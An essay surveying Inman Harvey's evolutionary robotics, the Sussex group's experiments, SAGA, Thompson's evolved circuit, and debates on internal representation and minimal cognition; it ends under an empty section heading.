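# Inman Harvey's evolutionary robotics: its influence, its critics and its defence

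## Evolved robots and the case against internal representation, 1988 to 2000

Inman Harvey (1948–2026) was a researcher at the University of Sussex in England and one of the founders of evolutionary robotics, which uses repeated selection and mutation, instead of design by hand, to produce robot controllers and sometimes robot bodies. It is part of artificial life, the study of living and lifelike processes by building them in software, hardware or chemistry. Harvey wrote a doctoral thesis on the artificial evolution of adaptive behaviour, worked with his Sussex colleagues Phil Husbands and Dave Cliff through the 1990s, and later directed a master's course in the field.

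The robots served a philosophical purpose. Harvey took a dynamical approach to the mind, which explains behaviour by how variables in the brain, body and environment affect one another and change over time. He thought most talk of internal representations, states inside an agent that supposedly stand for something outside it, was confused.

The Sussex group opposed what the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks called the sense-model-plan-act architecture, in which a program turned sensor readings into a model of the robot's surroundings, a planner reasoned about the model, and the motors carried out the plan. The design came from "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI, which treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols by rules. In *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational*, a 2002 talk published in 2005, Harvey thought the design confused the observer's problem with the problem facing the thing observed.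 An astronomer computes the date of the next eclipse, but the sun and moon compute nothing as they move. In the same way, predicting what an animal will do next is a problem for whoever is watching it, and it does not follow that the animal's brain is running the calculation.

Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992) also made a practical case against designing controllers by hand. In *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, they argued that the difficulty grows with the number of possible interactions between a controller's parts, which rises much faster than the number of parts. Brooks had already dropped the split into perception, planning and action, and built robots from layers of simple behaviours, each linking sensors to motors, but he still designed the layers himself. The Sussex group proposed specifying only what the robot should achieve and letting artificial evolution settle whether and how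 to divide up the work.

### The evolutionary loop and the networks it shapes

The loop starts with a population of genotypes, strings of artificial DNA that may contain only 0s and 1s. The experimenter fixes a rule for turning a genotype into a controller. In the simplest case, the string lists the controller's components and connections. A computer builds the first controller, tests it on a robot in a short trial, and gives the resulting behaviour a score, called its fitness. It then does the same for every other genotype, usually on the same robot. High scorers have a better chance of becoming parents. Their offspring inherit a mixture of the parents' strings with a few random mutations, and the new generation goes through the same trials.

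Most of the human skill goes into designing the fitness score. Harvey gave the example of a robot that should cross a crowded floor without bumping into things. If the score rewards distance travelled, evolution will typically produce a robot that spins quickly in a tight circle, so the score has to favour fairly straight movement. Individual robots receive no feedback on how well they are doing. This distinguishes the method from backpropagation, the training method of deep learning, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error.

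Brooks had suggested evolving programs in a high-level language. Harvey and colleagues preferred a genotype that describes a network of simple units. They argued that high-level building blocks build in the designer's prejudices and make small improvements harder to find. They also wanted signals that take time to travel and connections that can form loops, so that the network has continuing activity of its own.

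A favourite choice at Sussex and elsewhere became the continuous-time recurrent neural network, or CTRNN, which the American researcher Randall Beer had studied in detail. Each unit obeys this equation:

τᵢ · dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ

Here yᵢ is the activation of unit i, and dyᵢ/dt is its rate of change. The time constant τᵢ, a positive number, sets how slowly the unit responds. The term −yᵢ makes activation decay without input to sustain it. The sum runs over all units j in the network. The weight wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i, which can be positive or negative, and θⱼ is a bias that shifts the level at which unit j becomes active. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Iᵢ is input from outside the network, such as a sensor reading. Evolution typically sets the weights, biases and time constants.

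Some units drive the motors, the motors move the body, and the movement changes the sensor readings that enter as Iᵢ. What the robot does therefore depends on the world as well as on the network's equations. Harvey also cited a 1993 proof by Funahashi and Nakamura that a CTRNN with enough units can approximate any smoothly changing dynamical system as closely as desired. The proof does not show that evolution will find such a network.

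### A robot that approaches a triangle

In *Seeing the Light*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994) evolved controllers on a physical robot with a camera, which they believed nobody had done before. Every trial took place in the real world, which avoided the reality gap, the loss of performance when a controller evolved in simulation is moved to a real robot. The robot was a cylinder about 15 centimetres across, hanging from an overhead gantry whose motors moved it roughly as a pair of wheels would. Its camera pointed down at a tilted mirror that turned with the robot's heading.

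The camera produced an image of 64 by 64 pixels, but the controller received only three brightness values from it. Each genotype specified the size and position of three circular patches in the image, called receptive fields. Each patch supplied one value from 0 to 15, averaged from 25 pixels. A second part of the genotype, which could vary in length, specified a recurrent network. This network was simpler than a CTRNN and had connections of equal strength, time delays, added noise, and "veto" links that could silence a unit completely.

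The population was only 30, and each generation took about an hour and a half to test. The group worked up to the triangle in stages. First the robot had to approach a strip of white paper 150 centimetres wide on a dark wall. It made four runs of about 25 seconds from different headings, and only the worst counted, which favoured reliable controllers. Two attempts from random genotypes had made almost no progress after 15 generations. The experimenters then picked one random controller whose behaviour looked promising and filled the population with copies of it. In fewer than ten generations, this population produced robots that found the target. It then became the starting point for a target only 22 centimetres wide, which took another six generations. The best of the resulting controllers could also follow a moving white cylinder, although nobody had selected for that ability.

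For the last task the group fixed two white shapes to the wall, a triangle and a rectangle, both 21 centimetres wide and 29.5 centimetres high. Twenty times in each trial, the scoring program added D − d to the robot's score, where D is the triangle's distance from a fixed origin and d is its distance from the robot. The program tripled that amount when the robot was near the triangle, and subtracted a penalty when the robot was within the same distance of the rectangle. Starting from the small-target population, about 15 generations of evolution produced controllers that steered the robot to the triangle and avoided the rectangle from all four starting positions.

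The group then took the best one apart. It used only two of its three receptive fields, and its behaviour came down to this:

| Field 1 | Field 2 | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Turns on the spot |
| High | Low | Turns |
| Medium | Medium | Turns |
| High | High | Turns |
| Low | High | Goes straight ahead |

So the robot turns until field 2 is bright and field 1 is dark, and then drives forward. This can happen at the edge of either shape. If the shape is the rectangle, both fields soon become bright as the robot approaches, and it turns away towards the triangle. If the shape is the triangle, field 1 also brightens, but a slight turn darkens it again because of where the two fields lie relative to the triangle's outline, and the robot continues with little change of direction.

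The solution is neat but narrow, since the trials involved only one triangle and one rectangle and so are no evidence of a general ability to recognise triangles. Harvey and colleagues openly reported how opportunistic evolution could be. Some controllers from the earlier task chased spots of reflected light around the walls. A software fault had turned one touch input into a source of random noise, and the controller that tracked the moving cylinder had come to depend on that noise. Harvey and colleagues also warned that they had too few runs for any statistical claim about starting from copies or working up in stages. In 1997, *Evolutionary Robotics*, a survey by Harvey, Husbands and colleagues of what they called the Sussex approach, added results from simulated agents that evolved alongside one another and from a real robot whose controller had evolved directly in electronic hardware.

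### SAGA: adding complexity a little at a time

The staged experiment followed a plan Harvey had worked out two years earlier. A genetic algorithm, the standard computer version of the evolutionary loop, normally searches a space of fixed size for the answer to a fixed problem. Nobody can list in advance everything a robot may need to do, so its genotype has to be able to grow. Harvey (1992), in *Species Adaptation Genetic Algorithms* (SAGA), asked how a genotype could grow without breaking what already worked.

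His answer depends on how genes interact. If each gene's effect depends on only a few others, adding one gene leaves the rest contributing much as before, so the offspring's fitness will probably be close to its parent's. If a large block is added at once, the parent's fitness no longer predicts the offspring's. Harvey called this a long jump, and borrowed a result from the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman that after each successful long jump, the average wait for the next doubles. Long jumps may succeed early on, but successful ones soon become very rare. Genotypes can therefore keep growing only in small steps, each of which spreads through the whole population before the next arrives. The population then stays genetically similar, or "converged", and evolves as a species.

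Harvey tested the idea with 100 genotypes of 16 genes each. Random tables set each gene's contribution to fitness according to its own value and those of two neighbours. He ran two trials, both with a fitness bonus for greater length. In one, a tenth of the offspring could lengthen by up to half. In the other, a genotype could grow by only one gene at a time. Average length rose steadily under the one-gene rule but hardly changed under the looser one.

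Harvey meant SAGA as the route from simple robots to complicated ones. Harvey's *FAQ SAGA*, an undated web page, described the aim as taking a population evolved for task N and evolving it further for task N+1, because starting again from random genotypes each time would be impractical. The page also gave a rule of thumb for binary genotypes under ordinary selection of about one mutation per offspring in the part of the genotype that affects fitness. If 67 positions out of 100 matter, the rate is about 1.5 mutations over the whole string. Being wrong by a factor of two or three does little harm. Mutations in the remaining positions leave fitness unchanged, and Harvey thought them useful because they let a population drift through equally fit genotypes until a better one is within reach.

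The 1992 simulation used only tables of random numbers, with no robots or behaviour. It supports the claim about how genotypes can lengthen, but not the separate speculation that longer genotypes would bring anything like higher cognition. Harvey pointed out that a species can reach only those designs connected to its starting point by an unbroken chain of viable ancestors, even if better designs exist elsewhere.

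### Who represents what to whom?

In *Untimed and Misrepresented*, Harvey (1992) gave his standard reply to claims like the one that some part of the triangle robot's network represents the triangle, or at least an edge. He argued that representation involves four parties, with the formula "P is used by Q to represent R to S". P is the symbol, Q is whoever uses it, R is the thing it refers to, and S is the audience. A beckoning finger means "come here" only among people who share the convention; in Turkey, people use a different gesture. When a programmer names a variable "pop_size", she uses it to represent the size of a population to herself and to others who work with the program.

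Inside a neural network it is much less clear who Q and S could be. Harvey accepted one answer, which is that an observer can divide the network into modules, such as layers, and treat the activity passing between them as messages. But there are usually many ways to divide a network, with little reason to prefer one, and each gives different messages. On this view, saying that a network contains internal representations is shorthand for proposing one such division. Harvey's pre-2006 home page, *Inman Harvey*, lists careless use of the phrase "internal representation" among his "pet hates".

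Harvey's conclusion was weaker than a denial that brains contain representations. He said that talk of representation might be useful in some circumstances, and that only experiment could settle which. But he denied that every part of a brain must divide into modules that make such talk worthwhile.

An opponent can also reject the formula at the outset. If a state represents whatever it reliably tracks, or whatever it has the biological function of tracking, there may be no need for a user and an audience. Harvey challenged people with other criteria to spell them out, and to explain how one symbol can mean different things to different communities. That is a good question about words and gestures, but it has less force against a nerve cell that responds to edges, because no community has to agree on what the cell responds to. Much of the disagreement is over what "representation" should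 mean, and Harvey later blamed a good deal of wasted argument on people using the term in incompatible senses (*Misrepresentations*, 2008). There was also a practical difficulty, as Cliff and Noble found in *Knowledge-based vision and simple visual machines* (1997), where internal representations proved hard to identify in evolved vision systems.

Harvey's second argument was that an agent can be described physically or in terms of goals, beliefs and desires, and that anyone explaining how the two descriptions are related must not use the terms of the second in the first. A clockmaker can specify a clock in terms of weights, cogs and springs without mentioning timekeeping. A robot's infra-red sensor puts out a voltage that depends on the distance to the nearest object, but also on that object's surface and the surrounding light. To label this output "distance to wall" is to attribute to the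 sensor knowledge that the explanation was supposed to account for.

The third argument was about the word "state". In dynamics, a brain's state is the list of values of all its relevant variables at one instant, and these values are always changing, whereas a belief or a fear lasts for a while. Harvey concluded that a state of mind cannot be a brain state in this sense, any more than "running fast" is the position of a clock's cogs at a given moment. A defender of mind-brain identity could reply that some part of the brain holds a stable pattern for as long as the belief lasts. Harvey accepted that this claim was coherent, though he wanted a different name for it. He answered that some robots show mental states with no such pattern inside them, so a full explanation has to include the environment. The triangle robot is a modest example. Field 2 can be bright and field 1 dark when the robot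 faces either shape, and the two cases differ in what happens as it moves closer.

### Philosophy of mind with a screwdriver

Harvey called this way of working "philosophy of mind with a screwdriver", and *Publications by Inman Harvey* lists a paper from 2000 with nearly the same title. The method is to take a claim that some mental ability requires a special ingredient, then build a machine that has the ability but lacks the ingredient. If the machine works, it is an existence proof that the claim is false. Harvey thought this was harder than armchair philosophy, because a robot built on a careless assumption may fail. Evolving the robots kept the builder's assumptions to a minimum, which is why Harvey, Di Paolo and colleagues (2005), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, recommended evolution for studying minimal models of cognition.

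The main limit of an existence proof of this kind, as Harvey said, is that a mechanism that produces some behaviour in a robot need not be the one that animals or people use. The triangle robot shows that telling two shapes apart does not always require an internal model of them, but it does not show how a bee or a child does it. The proof also covers only the ability tested, and people can disagree about whether the robot really has that ability or merely something that resembles it from outside.

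Success at one task does not carry over to tasks that involve absent or abstract things and so seem to need representation. Harvey distinguished explicit reasoning, which he thought only humans with language could do, from behaviour that is rational in the sense that evolution has fitted it to an agent's circumstances. He wrote that his robots showed only the second kind of rationality, and that the group's work on communication and coordination between robots was "one very small stepping stone" towards explicit reasoning.

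## How Harvey's approach spread through Sussex and artificial life, 1996 to 2026

Harvey's ideas spread mainly through the University of Sussex, where he worked. Phil Husbands wrote in the university's *Obituary* (2026) that the robot experiments soon became well known, and that his and Harvey's research group, Evolutionary and Adaptive Systems, grew quickly and drew students from all over the world. In 1996 Harvey became a founding member of the Centre for Computational Neuroscience and Robotics, which linked the university's computing school with its School of Biological Sciences. He joined the faculty in 1999 and took over the master's course in Evolutionary and Adaptive Systems the next year. Husbands wrote that Harvey retired in 2011, but Harvey wrote in *FAQ Index* that he left the university's employment in December 2010.

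The course introduced students to Harvey's research questions. In his 1997 master's dissertation, for example, Lionel Barnett studied how populations evolve when many mutations leave fitness unchanged, one of Harvey's favourite subjects. Harvey put the full text on his home page and also ran an informal reading group on artificial life. Not every Sussex graduate counts as his student. Josh Bongard, who later helped design xenobots (tiny organisms built from frog cells), took a master's degree at Sussex in the late 1990s, before Harvey directed the course, and then a doctorate in Zurich under Rolf Pfeifer.

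The work also spread through conferences. Harvey and Husbands organised the Fourth European Conference on Artificial Life in Brighton in July 1997 and edited its proceedings. In 2007 Harvey helped edit the proceedings of the ninth, in Lisbon. In 2001 and 2002 he also worked on a six-legged walking machine, 4.5 metres across and strong enough to carry a person. Its builders intended it for performance art and to demonstrate the dynamical approach to walking.

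Husbands wrote that Harvey successfully supervised many doctoral candidates, but named none of them. The main evidence of whom Harvey worked with is therefore his joint papers, which do not show whether a co-author was a student or a colleague.

### Thompson's tone-recognition circuit

Adrian Thompson, a researcher in the same Sussex school, moved artificial evolution from robot controllers to electronic hardware. Harvey wrote several papers with him in 1996 and 1997. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Thompson credited Harvey's theory of how genotypes should grow and mutate (SAGA) and thanked him along with other colleagues. These papers show that Harvey collaborated with Thompson and contributed theory to his work, but not that he was Thompson's supervisor.

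Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits a computer can rewire by writing bits into its memory. The chip had 64 by 64 cells, each able to perform a simple logical function and pass signals to its four neighbours. Thompson used only a 10 by 10 corner, and a genotype of 1,800 bits specified the wiring and function of those 100 cells.

The circuit had to tell a tone of 1 kilohertz from one of 10 kilohertz by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the waves would have made this easy, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal crosses each cell in a few billionths of a second, and the circuit had to distinguish waves that last about a hundred thousand times longer. Thompson wrote that many people thought it could not work.

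Each generation had 50 genotypes. The computer loaded each one onto the real chip and played it ten half-second tones in random order, five of each pitch. An electronic integrator added up the output voltage over each tone, giving a reading i. Fitness depended on the difference between the two sets of readings:

F ∝ | k₁ Σ i(1 kHz) − k₂ Σ i(10 kHz) |

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so a circuit could use high voltage for either tone. Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that just copied its input to its output would score zero. When he left them at 1, tiny measurement effects raised the scores of these useless circuits and evolution got stuck on them. An earlier scoring method, which checked only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, had also failed because it gave no credit for small improvements.

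The best circuit of each generation went through several quite different stages:

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost steadily high for 1 kHz, still a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches |
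| 3,500 | Correct except for infrequent spikes |
| 4,100 | No visible errors |

The run went on to generation 5,000 and took two to three weeks, almost all of it spent playing tones. Thompson then looked for cells he could freeze at a constant value without harming performance, and found that only 32 of the 100 mattered. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet freezing one of them badly harmed performance. Thompson suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. A human designer would normally rule out such effects, because design on paper depends on splitting a circuit into parts with few, known interactions.

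The same freedom made the circuit fragile. It worked perfectly across the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but made errors when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he loaded the final population onto a different corner of the same chip, the best genotype lost about 7% of its fitness. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and another 100 generations of evolution restored full performance. Thompson proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and voltages, so that no circuit could depend on one chip's peculiarities.

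The Sussex group had argued against high-level building blocks, and Thompson extended the argument to clocks and separate modules, which engineers use to make circuits understandable. His result, from one successful run on one chip, is an existence proof in Harvey's sense because it shows that a circuit can do this job without either. It does not show whether evolution can produce large circuits this way.

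In 1998 the magazine Discover described Thompson as a founding member of a field called evolvable hardware, and Springer published his doctoral thesis as *Hardware Evolution*. Other researchers took up the problem of scale. At University College London, Gordon (2005), in *Exploiting Development to Enhance the Scalability of Hardware Evolution*, addressed it by using development, in which the genotype guides the growth of a circuit instead of listing every connection. Harvey's home page had listed the same idea, under the name artificial morphogenesis, as a critically important problem for artificial evolution.

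### Ochoa and the mutation rate

Thompson used Harvey's theory and a little experimentation to set his mutation rate at an average of 2.7 changes per genotype. If the 32 working cells are a fair guide to how much of the genotype affected fitness, an average of about 0.9 changes per genotype fell in that part, close to the one per offspring that Harvey recommended.

Harvey's rule of thumb has its roots in the error threshold, an idea that the chemist Manfred Eigen developed for evolving molecules. Suppose L positions in a genotype matter and each mutates with probability u. An offspring inherits all of them intact with probability (1 − u)ᴸ, which is close to e⁻ᵘᴸ when u is small. If the best genotype leaves σ times as many offspring as its rivals, it can hold its place only while σe⁻ᵘᴸ is greater than 1, or in other words while

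uL < ln σ

Here uL is the average number of mutations per offspring that affect fitness. The limit is about 0.7 when σ is 2 and about 1.6 when σ is 5. Because the limit depends on the logarithm of σ, it stays near one mutation per offspring across a wide range of selection strengths. Above it, mutation destroys good genotypes faster than selection can copy them. A rate just below it gives the population the most variation it can have without losing those genotypes.

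This simple model assumes an unlimited population and no mixing of genes between parents, whereas genetic algorithms have small populations and usually do mix genes. Gabriela Ochoa studied the effects of these differences. Harvey's publication list has five papers with her from 1999 and 2000, four of them also with Hilary Buxton, on how error thresholds relate to the best mutation rate and how recombination, finite populations and selection pressure affect that relationship. The papers show that Ochoa and Harvey collaborated closely, but not whether he supervised her. She turned a practical rule from his robotics into a general question about genetic algorithms that people with no interest in robots or minds could use.

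### From evolved agents to enactive cognitive science

Eduardo Izquierdo stayed closer to Harvey's original programme. He and Harvey produced half a dozen papers and talks between 2005 and 2008, the last of the papers with Randall Beer, whose networks the Sussex group had adopted. The list of publications shows only that they worked together. They studied learning in networks whose connections never change. Most neural networks learn by adjusting their connections. But the slower units of a CTRNN can carry traces of an event long after it has ended, so a network with fixed weights may respond differently to the same input because of what happened earlier. Harvey had already explored this with Elio Tuci and Matt Quinn in 2002. Izquierdo extended it to associative learning and to imprinting, in which a young animal learns early on what kind of surroundings it is in. If such networks can learn,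 experience can change behaviour without rewriting a stored record.

Ezequiel Di Paolo changed more of what he took from Harvey. *Ezequiel A. Di Paolo*, a profile by IAS-Research, his research group in the Basque Country, lists a Sussex doctorate, then a senior post there and a period as co-director of the master's course. It does not name his doctoral supervisor. From 2003 to 2014, as a colleague with his own research programme, he published with Harvey on subjects including two-legged walking robots and the use of evolved agents to study cognition.

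That programme is the enactive approach, which treats cognition as something a living being does in keeping itself alive, and holds that things have meaning for the organism because they help or threaten it. It shares Harvey's emphasis on bodies, worlds and continuous interaction, and his doubts about internal representation. But it raises a difficulty for evolutionary robotics. The triangle robot approached triangles because its experimenters had rewarded ancestors that did so, and reaching the triangle made no difference to the robot itself. Di Paolo wanted models in which behaviour matters to the agent. In 2010, for example, he, Matthew Egbert and Xabier Barandiaran published a minimal model of chemotaxis (movement guided by chemicals) in which the agent's metabolism governs where it goes.

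Di Paolo also extended the work from single agents to pairs. His simulations with Tom Froese and others studied how two agents can stay in contact through the pattern of their interaction. With Hanne De Jaegher, he developed "participatory sense-making", an account of how people create meaning together. Two European Union projects on related subjects, both with Di Paolo as a principal investigator, began in 2011. Much of this work draws on phenomenology and the biology of self-maintaining systems as well as Sussex robotics, so Harvey's contribution is hard to separate.

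### Daisyworld and regulation without a target

Harvey also argued from simple models on subjects far from robotics. From 2004 he worked on Daisyworld, an imaginary planet that James Lovelock and Andrew Watson invented to defend Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, the idea that life helps keep the Earth fit for life. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm the planet, while white ones reflect sunlight and cool it. Both grow best at the same moderate temperature. As the sun slowly brightens, the mix of daisies changes and the planet's temperature stays within a range that suits them.

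Even one kind of daisy can produce some regulation. If there are only black daisies and the planet is slightly warmer than is ideal for them, further warming kills some of them, which removes part of the heat they were adding. If there are only white daisies and the planet is slightly too cool for them, further cooling thins them out, so they reflect less sunlight. Unlike a thermostat, the planet has nothing that stores a target temperature or measures the distance from it. Harvey saw the same kind of loop in perception, and his paper titles from these years link Daisyworld to phototaxis, the movement of an animal or robot towards light.

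James Dyke wrote four papers with Harvey on these models between 2005 and 2008. These papers, too, are evidence only of collaboration. *Environmental Regulation Can Arise under Minimal Assumptions*, which they wrote with Jamie McDonald-Gibson and Di Paolo, appeared in the *Journal of Theoretical Biology*. The work brought Harvey's style of argument to ecologists and Earth scientists, who could judge it without taking a position on minds.

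Harvey went further in 2019, when the title of a conference abstract called Gaian homeostasis "inevitable". The models do not establish this for the Earth. In Daisyworld, living things alter the variable that limits their growth, but only observation can show how far real organisms do the same.

### Recognition and the reach of different ideas

The International Society for Artificial Life gave Harvey a Lifetime Achievement Award in 2015. He died on 5 June 2026. Husbands called him "enormously influential" in an obituary for the University of Sussex, then wrote a full obituary with Di Paolo for the journal *Artificial Life*. Nehaniv, Lewis, Nichele and colleagues (2026) dedicated *ALIFE 2026*, the proceedings of that August's artificial life conference in Waterloo, Ontario, to his memory and called him "a towering figure". These tributes are good evidence of the esteem and affection he enjoyed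 in his own field. But they come from friends and collaborators, and a dedication in an artificial life volume is little evidence of his standing among psychologists, neuroscientists or engineers.

Citations are a rougher but more independent guide to which ideas spread. In late 2024, Harvey's most-cited papers on Google Scholar included *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995), on using simulation to evolve controllers for real robots; *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics* (1993); and the 1997 survey of the Sussex approach. All three are about how to evolve robots, and Harvey wrote them with Husbands and others. Some citations may also come from critics, and researchers were already using genetic algorithms for design before Harvey entered the field.

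The methods were easier to adopt than the philosophy because they did not depend on it. An engineer can evolve a circuit, or a programmer choose a mutation rate, while believing that brains are full of representations. Companies could use the methods too. Harvey worked with BT researchers on evolutionary search, and with another team on predicting how well the body would absorb oral drugs. The case against internal representation remained central mainly in two of the lines of work that grew up around him, Izquierdo's evolved networks and Di Paolo's enactive cognitive science.

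## Whether minimal agents can lead to higher cognition, 1994 to 2026

An objection from 1994 applies to both Izquierdo's networks and Di Paolo's enactive approach. In *Doing Without Representing?*, the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio accepted that some robots manage without internal representations, but denied that anyone could generalise from those robots to planning, imagination or abstract thought, which they called "representation-hungry". Minimal agents are kept as simple as possible while still showing one cognitive ability. If Clark and Toribio were right, such agents might explain very little about thinking, even if they explained a good deal about steering.

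### The argument from absent things

Facchin, in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, reconstructs the objection as an argument from evidence. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The robots that work without representations do tasks in which signals from their surroundings are enough to guide them.
2. People and animals also deal successfully with things that send them no usable signal.
3. They must get the information from somewhere. Since it is not in the signals reaching them, the obvious explanation is that something inside them stands in for the missing thing.
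4. Nobody has yet explained these abilities in any other way.

It is therefore too early to say that cognition in general works without representations.

Clark and Toribio's main examples were Rodney Brooks's robots and Randall Beer's simulated insects. They also mentioned the governor of a steam engine, whose spinning weights open and close a valve to keep the engine's speed steady. Supporters of the dynamical approach liked to use the governor as a model of the mind. The Sussex robot that approached a triangle, described in a paper published the same year, is open to the same complaint, because the triangle came into view whenever the robot turned the right way.

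Some of the things that send no usable signal are absent, such as tomorrow morning's coffee or the number 3. Others, which Clark and Toribio called abstract, do send signals, but these are too "complex and unruly" to act on directly. Facchin's example is the pope's belongings, since a ring and a robe look nothing alike and neither looks like papal property. Clark and Toribio's example was macaques. A monkey that grooms a high-ranking female tends to get her support in fights, so other monkeys avoid fighting one they have seen grooming her, even long after the grooming has stopped.

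Clark and Toribio allowed that someone might one day explain all this without representations. Their objection is weaker against Harvey, who had never claimed that brains contain no representations, than against philosophers who reject them altogether. But it calls for experiments in which a minimal agent has to deal with something its sensors cannot currently detect.

### Learning and counting in small networks

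The CTRNNs that Harvey and Izquierdo evolved to learn with fixed connections come close to this, because they had to use past experience. Most earlier evolved learners only had to tell two situations apart. In *Learning on a Continuum in Evolved Dynamical Node Networks*, Izquierdo-Torres and Harvey pointed out that many real problems involve a continuous range of possibilities, as when a young bird learns to recognise its parent. In *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in an Evolved Situated Agent*, Izquierdo and Harvey (2007) then evolved an agent that searched for food, learned which of two temperatures went with it, and could relearn this later in life.

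*Associative learning on a continuum in evolved dynamical networks* (Izquierdo, Harvey and Beer, 2008) combined the two problems. The networks had to associate food with a temperature, drawn either from a fixed set of values or from a continuous range. With the fixed set, the most successful networks worked like a finite state machine, a system with a limited number of distinct conditions and rules for moving between them. No such machine fitted the networks' behaviour when the range was continuous, so the researchers described them as a "continuous state machine".

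These agents meet part of the challenge. Two agents that sense the same temperature may need to act differently because of what happened to them earlier, so the present signal is not enough. But they can still sense the temperature when they act, which makes the task much easier than planning tomorrow's breakfast. A believer in representations could also welcome the result, because an internal state that depends on the learned temperature looks like a record of it, held in the network's activity instead of its connections. The experiment is good evidence that learning does not require connections to change, but it leaves open whether something inside the network represents what it has learned.

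Izquierdo went further in 2024 with a task based on honeybees. Biologists had trained bees to fly down a tunnel past a row of identical landmarks, one of which had food at its base. Even when the biologists changed the distances, the bees could find the right landmark as long as it was no further along than the fourth. *Evolution of Embodied Agents on a Numerical Cognition Task* reduced this to an agent moving back and forth along a line. The agent had one sensor for landmarks, one for food, and a CTRNN of three to seven neurons.

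Each trial had two halves of 300 time units. In the first, the agent explored the line and could find food at one of the landmarks. Izquierdo then removed the food, put the agent back at the start, and scored it on how close it stayed to the landmark where the food had been. The landmarks looked identical and their positions and spacing varied, so the agent could not tell them apart by distance. Evolution went through four stages, starting with fixed positions and ending with a short delay between the two halves. A population moved to the next stage only when its best member scored above 0.99 out of 1.

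Izquierdo made 100 evolutionary runs of 10,000 generations for each combination of landmarks and neurons, 1,200 runs in all. The table gives the number of runs that reached the last stage and scored above 0.99 there.

| Landmarks | 3 neurons | 4 neurons | 5 neurons | 6 neurons | 7 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 10 | not tried | not tried |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | not tried |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

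Five neurons can be enough for five landmarks, one more than the bees managed. The 22 successful agents from the three-landmark task also coped with new arrangements, across a range of positions and spacings 5.9 to 36.9 times as large as the one they had evolved with.

Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a representation-hungry task, because the food is gone when the agent has to act and nothing about the third landmark identifies it as the third. But the agents may not be counting in the ordinary sense. Every landmark was two units wide, so an agent could add up the total stimulation it received and stop when the total reached the right level. Making one landmark twice as wide would test for this, because an agent that was adding up stimulation would stop too early. Izquierdo named this as a limitation and left the question of how the agents count to later work.

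The number of successes also fell quickly as the number of landmarks grew, from 22 in 300 runs with three to 7 in 400 with four and 3 in 500 with five. Izquierdo thought the strict 0.99 threshold was partly responsible, since most runs never left the first stage. Even so, going from three to five is a very small step towards arithmetic, and an agent with a single landmark sensor cannot use its skill to count anything else, such as days, as a person can.

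### Measuring what memory adds to the senses

An agent can pass a test like this and still contain representations. In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) used evolutionary robotics to argue that such an agent probably will contain them. They thought that robotics without representations had stalled, and that evolution would normally produce representations whenever a task was complex enough to need them. To test this, they needed a way to measure representation from outside.

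Their measure uses entropy, written H, which is the amount of uncertainty about something in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The information that two things share, written I, is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Let E be the state of the environment, S the state of the agent's sensors and M the state of the rest of its network. The amount of representation, R, is the information that M and E share once S is known:

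R = H(E) + H(M) + H(S) − H(E, M, S) − I(S : E) − I(S : M)

Here H(E, M, S) is the uncertainty about all three together. The last two terms remove what the sensors already reveal. Without them, a digital camera would count as representing its surroundings, because its internal state matches whatever is in front of it.

Suppose a block is equally likely to be moving left or right, so that H(E) is one bit. The agent saw the block a moment ago and set a single memory unit to 1 for right or 0 for left. The block is now out of sight, and the sensors read the same whichever way it is moving. The first row of the table gives the result for this case. In the second row, the sensors still show the direction and the memory unit only copies them. In the third, the sensors are blank and the memory unit is set at random.

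| Case | H(E) | H(M) | H(S) | H(E, M, S) | I(S : E) | I(S : M) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers the direction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies the sensors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Random memory | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the agent that remembers something its sensors no longer show gets a score above zero.

The experiment adapted a task by Beer in which an agent has to catch some falling objects and avoid others. In Beer's version the objects fell straight down, and an agent could succeed without memory. Marstaller and colleagues made the blocks fall diagonally, and the agent had to catch those two units wide and avoid those four units wide. Its four sensors had a gap in the middle, so only three of the eight possible sensor patterns identified a block by themselves. The agent had to compare what it sensed at different moments to work out a block's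 size and direction.

They evolved two kinds of controller with 16 units each, using 200 runs of 10,000 generations for each kind. One was a neural network. The other, called a Markov brain, was a network of logic gates whose wiring and rules both evolved. Eighteen of the 200 Markov brain runs ended with an agent that handled all 80 test cases correctly. The best neural networks got 77 right. On average, R rose over the generations in both kinds, and the Markov brains came to rely less on their latest sensor readings.

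The link with success was much weaker than one would expect from that average. Fitness and R had a clear correlation of 0.55 across the final Markov brains, but the correlation across the final neural networks was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. Marstaller and colleagues suggested that it is harder for memories to form in neural networks, but the result counts against their broader hope that R would predict the success of any cognitive system. It is a particular problem for applying R to Harvey's agents, which were also neural networks, although of a different type.

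### Does a correlation need a user?

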